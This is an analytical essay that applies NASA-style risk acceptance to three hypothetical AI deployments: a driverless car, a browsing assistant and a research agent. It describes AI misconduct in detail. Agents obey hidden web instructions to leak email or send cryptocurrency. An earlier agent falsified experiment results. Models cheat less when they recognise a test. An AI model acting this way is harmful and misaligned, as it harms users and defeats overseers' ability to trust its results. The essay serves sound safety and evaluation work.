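A weak answer to one question can be tolerable if another answer is strong, so the answers don't add up to a score. NASA couldn't stop Orion's descent once it had begun, so it needed some protection in case its models were wrong. The torch test was evidence that the structure under the Avcoat would provide that protection.

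A developer can then release the system, restrict its use, test further or wait. NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) give managers similar options, including accepting a risk, mitigating it and researching it. One named person, not a committee, must be accountable for each risk that NASA accepts, and must record the assumptions behind the decision so that someone can recheck them later. Cancelling a promised test counts as accepting a risk. This rule would suit AI companies, because a company that drops planned tests to meet a launch date may not notice that it has made a safety decision.

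NASA's safety policy also covers people who can't be asked for their consent. It generally requires consent from an official who represents those exposed to harm, and the agency's Administrator represents the general public (NASA, 2022). An AI company can name an executive to sign for each known failure, but nobody has chosen that executive to represent the public.

The table gives short answers for three imaginary systems. Numbers in the three cases are illustrative unless a source is named.

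| Question | Driverless car that misreads road works | Browsing assistant | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure? | Yes, with cones on a test track | Yes, with planted text | Only in an earlier version |
| Say where it will not occur? | Yes, where there are no road works | Only on pages that no stranger can write on | No |
| Keep use within those conditions? | On freeways, yes; near unexpected street works, no | No, but the developer can limit which accounts the assistant reaches | No, but the developer can confine the agent to closed-off computers |
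| Check the estimate on new data? | Yes, against next month's driving | Only against attacks that exist so far | Not if the agent recognises the tests |
| If the estimate is wrong? | A car may hit a worker | Users may lose money or private email | False results may spread into later research |
| Stop in time? | The fleet, yes; a car already among the cones, perhaps not | The service, yes; a payment already sent, no | Yes, if people check results before using them |
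| Agreement? | Passengers, yes; workers, only through a regulator | Users, partly; the people who write to them, no | The company can accept risks to itself, but not to the public |

### A driverless car kept off freeways

Suppose a company's cars fail to recognise road works one time in 50 and drive into them. The fleet covers a million miles a day. It drives 200,000 of those miles on freeways, where closures change too quickly for maps to help, and meets road works there 100 times a day. On streets, the cars avoid planned works but meet unexpected ones, such as a crew digging up a burst pipe, once every 40,000 miles.

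The company then bans freeway trips. If passengers make those trips on streets instead and the distances don't change, the fleet's street driving rises from 800,000 to a million miles a day.

| | Road works met per day | Cars driving in per day |
|---|---|---|
| Freeways before the ban | 100 | 2 |
| Streets before the ban | 20 | 0.4 |
| Freeways after the ban | 0 | 0 |
| Streets after the ban | 25 | 0.5 |

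The total falls 79%, from 2.4 cars a day to 0.5. The remaining cases are also less dangerous, because a car at 65 miles per hour carries almost seven times as much energy as the same car at 25. If we weight each case by that energy, the ban removes about 96% of the exposure.

The company should release the cars on streets and keep the ban. Even without knowing why its cars misread cones, it knows they can't misread them where there are none. Relying on more than that would be unwise, because Waymo's repair for a similar fault failed within months, which suggests that Waymo's explanation of the cause was incomplete.

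The company can easily check the estimate of 0.5 cars a day against the following month's driving, when it should see about 15 cases in 30 days. If the estimate is right, 25 or more cases would occur by chance in only about one month in 90. The company should therefore treat a count that high as evidence that the estimate is wrong and restrict street driving as well.

An opponent could reasonably object that the ban might injure more people than it protects. Suppose the cars have 0.7 injury crashes per million miles on streets (about Waymo's reported rate) and 0.3 on freeways. Moving 200,000 miles a day onto streets then adds 0.08 injury crashes a day, or about 29 a year. The ban prevents 1.9 entries into road works a day, so it reduces injuries only if more than about 1 in 24 of those entries would have hurt somebody.

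We can't tell from Waymo's record whether the true figure is above or below that. Its recall reports describe about two dozen closed-lane incidents, none of which caused an injury, but zero injuries in that many incidents is compatible with an injury rate as high as 12%.

The opponent could therefore be right about the number of injuries. The ban is still the better choice for now, because a car that hits a person on foot at freeway speed will probably kill them, while many street crashes cause minor injuries. The road workers also never agreed to the risk. But the company should use its cars' sensor data to measure how close they came to workers each time they entered a closed lane, which it can do even if nobody was hurt. If the cars nearly always stopped well short of people, the case for the ban would be much weaker.

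Better recognition of road works would also justify lifting the ban. If the company would accept one freeway entry a month, and its cars encountered road works 100 times a day, they could fail no more than once in 3,000 encounters. To show this, the company would need about 9,000 encounters without a failure. Test cars with specialists at the wheel would take six months to reach that number if they encountered 50 sets of road works a day.

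### A browsing assistant that attackers can reach

Suppose a browsing assistant reads 10 million pages a day, 1 page in 10,000 contains hostile instructions, and 0.5% of these attacks succeed. The assistant reads 1,000 hostile pages a day and follows the instructions on five of them. If attackers raise the hostile share to 1%, it reads 100,000 hostile pages and follows the instructions on 500, even though the model and its safeguards are no worse.

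The real web was less hostile than this when researchers last measured it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports planted instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages archived in October 2025, or about 1 in 124,000. At that rate, the assistant would obey one every two or three days. Many would do little harm, and the most common type told AI systems to return random numbers. But the researchers searched for known phrases, so they call their count a lower bound. They also found higher rates on some kinds of site, including job boards and shopping sites, where people might well send an assistant.

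The hostile share of the assistant's reading is growing, but currently too slowly to reach 1% soon. Google scanned several versions of the same web archive and found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace, a hundredfold increase would take a little over four years. Attackers could reach 1% much faster by planting instructions on sites the assistant reads often. If one shopping site accounts for 1% of the assistant's reading, an attacker who found a way to plant text across its product pages could raise the hostile share to 1% in a day.

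The 0.5% success rate is uncertain too. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, 13 models obeyed planted instructions in 0.2% to 3.9% of runs, depending on the page's format. The 0.2% figure is partly misleading because about a quarter of the runs in that format produced an error, often because the page was too long for the model. The planted instructions were also ordinary ones from the web, and the models only had to summarise a page.

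Determined attackers succeed more often. Anthropic gave an adaptive automated attacker 100 attempts in each test environment. Its attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Newer models resist attacks better, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is an excellent result, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, which would mean 23 failures a day instead of five. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, a developer would need about 600 scenarios without a successful attack, and attackers could still invent a method that those scenarios didn't include.

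For deliberate attacks, NASA sensibly lets its managers assume that the attacker is present and calculate the chance that the defences fail, since nobody can estimate reliably how often attacks will come. For the assistant, this puts the emphasis on how much damage a successful attack could do. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes real websites with hidden text designed to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments, which are usually impossible to reverse.

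The developer should therefore restrict the assistant. Suppose it works without the user's logins on 90% of pages and asks for confirmation before it pays, sends or publishes anything, and users catch 80% of the bad requests.

| Hostile share | Attacks obeyed per day | Of these, while logged in | Of these, missed by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 50 | 10 |

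These restrictions cut the serious failures by a factor of 50 whatever the hostile share is, provided attackers don't concentrate on pages that people read while logged in. Attackers probably would target those pages, since a user's email contains both private information and text from strangers. The developer should therefore assume a smaller reduction and block payments to new recipients outright.

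Waiting for a complete repair, as some people would want the developer to do, could mean waiting indefinitely. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection is not a technical problem that "you 'solve' and move on". Never releasing an assistant that can send money is defensible, but that policy is much harder to defend for an assistant that only reads public pages and has no accounts to misuse.

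Others would call the restrictions excessive. They are right that constant requests for confirmation teach people to click "yes", so the developer should require confirmation only for actions that are hard to undo. They would also point to the low failure rate, five in 10 million pages, but attackers partly control that rate, and relaxing the limits would make the assistant more profitable to attack.

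The developer also needs to decide in advance when to tighten the limits. If it will tolerate one serious failure a day, it should cut off access to email and payments when the hostile share reaches 1 in 1,000. The model's warnings could help the developer notice that the share is rising. In the tests by Khodayari and colleagues, commercial models whose weights are private flagged about 25% of planted instructions, so the developer should expect roughly 250 warnings a day at the start and 2,500 at the threshold. It can't rely on warnings alone, since in six runs a model identified the malicious instruction and obeyed it anyway.

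If failures surge to 500 a day and the developer takes six hours to notice and switch off the assistant, about 125 attacks will have succeeded. With the restrictions in place, only two or three of them would be serious. The developer could justify giving the assistant more access if it had strong evidence that new attackers still fail when they have plenty of time and know the safeguards.

### A research agent that may recognise its tests

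Suppose a company has an agent that plans and runs experiments on its own. An earlier version sometimes altered results to make an experiment look successful. The new version has not done this in 3,000 tests, so its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If it runs 1,000 experiments a day, it could still produce up to one altered result a day.

The limit is weaker if the agent recognised some of the tests and behaved better in them. If it recognised half and would never alter a result in those, only the other 1,500 tests count. The limit is then 1 in 500, or two false results a day. If it recognised all 3,000, the tests set no useful limit.

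A developer can do better than either counting recognised tests fully or ignoring them. Let *u* be the number of tests that the agent did not recognise and *k* the number that it did. Let *r* be how often it misbehaves in recognised tests compared with unrecognised ones, so that *r* = 1 means recognition makes no difference and *r* = 0 means it always behaves well when it recognises a test. After a clean run, the highest plausible failure rate in real use is about

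3 ÷ (*u* + *r* × *k*).

| Tests recognised | *r* | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| None | any | 1 in 1,000 |
| Half | 0.2 | 1 in 600 |
| Half | 0 | 1 in 500 |
| All | 0.2 | 1 in 200 |
| All | 0 | No useful limit |

Recent models differ greatly in *r*. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 57% to 53% for Claude Fable 5.1 (*r* of about 0.9) and from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2 (*r* of about 0.2). The post describes the work as tentative, and most of the comparison comes from a single task. The true *r* for Fable 5.2 could be even lower, since the model may have recognised some of the tests without the line.

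The assumption that the agent recognises half its tests is also realistic. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that in 43% of Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model connected its awareness of a test to a choice it made. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%. The share of tests that a model merely recognises could be higher. Developers can't measure that share just by reading what the model writes, because models don't always put such awareness into words, as Anthropic noted about Claude Mythos 5.

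Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Without one, a reader can't choose a value for *r*. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model might behave worse in a simulation because it realises its actions have no consequences. In that case *r* is above 1, and a clean result is stronger evidence of safety than it looks.

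The company should test further before it lets the agent work without supervision. If the agent recognised every test, the company should wait until it has tests that the agent does not recognise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a precedent for withholding judgement, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

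The best new tests would be real experiments. The company could let the agent run 3,000 of them on isolated computers and have experts rerun each one before anyone uses the result. If each rerun takes half a day, 30 experts would need ten weeks. This would give a limit of about 1 in 1,000 without the doubt about staged tests, provided the agent doesn't behave better because it expects its work to be checked.

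Another method is to interfere with the model's internal recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal signals so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Repeating the agent's 3,000 tests this way would be much quicker than rerunning real experiments. But Hua and colleagues knew what difference they had trained into their model, whereas the company doesn't know whether its agent behaves differently when tested.

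An opponent could reply that the effect the company is worried about is usually small. The same paper cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when the models say they are being tested. If *r* is 0.9, recognising half the tests barely matters, and ten weeks is a lot of expert time to spend on removing a small doubt. The opponent could add that human researchers don't have to pass 3,000 checks before starting work.

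This is a good argument for measuring *r* before spending ten weeks on checks, but not for assuming *r* is close to 1. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 came out about two months apart and gave very different results, so an average over older models is a poor guide to a new one. The company also can't easily measure *r* for altered results, because it hasn't seen the new agent alter any. It would have to use a more common fault, such as taking forbidden shortcuts, and assume that recognition affects both faults equally. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

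The comparison with human researchers is more persuasive for some uses than for others. If another team will repeat an experiment anyway, the agent can run it now, since that team would find a false result before it did much harm. The company should be much stricter if the agent's results decide whether a future model is safe to release, because a false result could then expose people outside the company to a risk that no manager there has the authority to accept for them.

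If the agent altered one result in the 3,000 supervised experiments, the highest plausible failure rate would rise only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. The company should still delay unsupervised use, because it would know that the old fault remained and would have an example to help it look for the cause.
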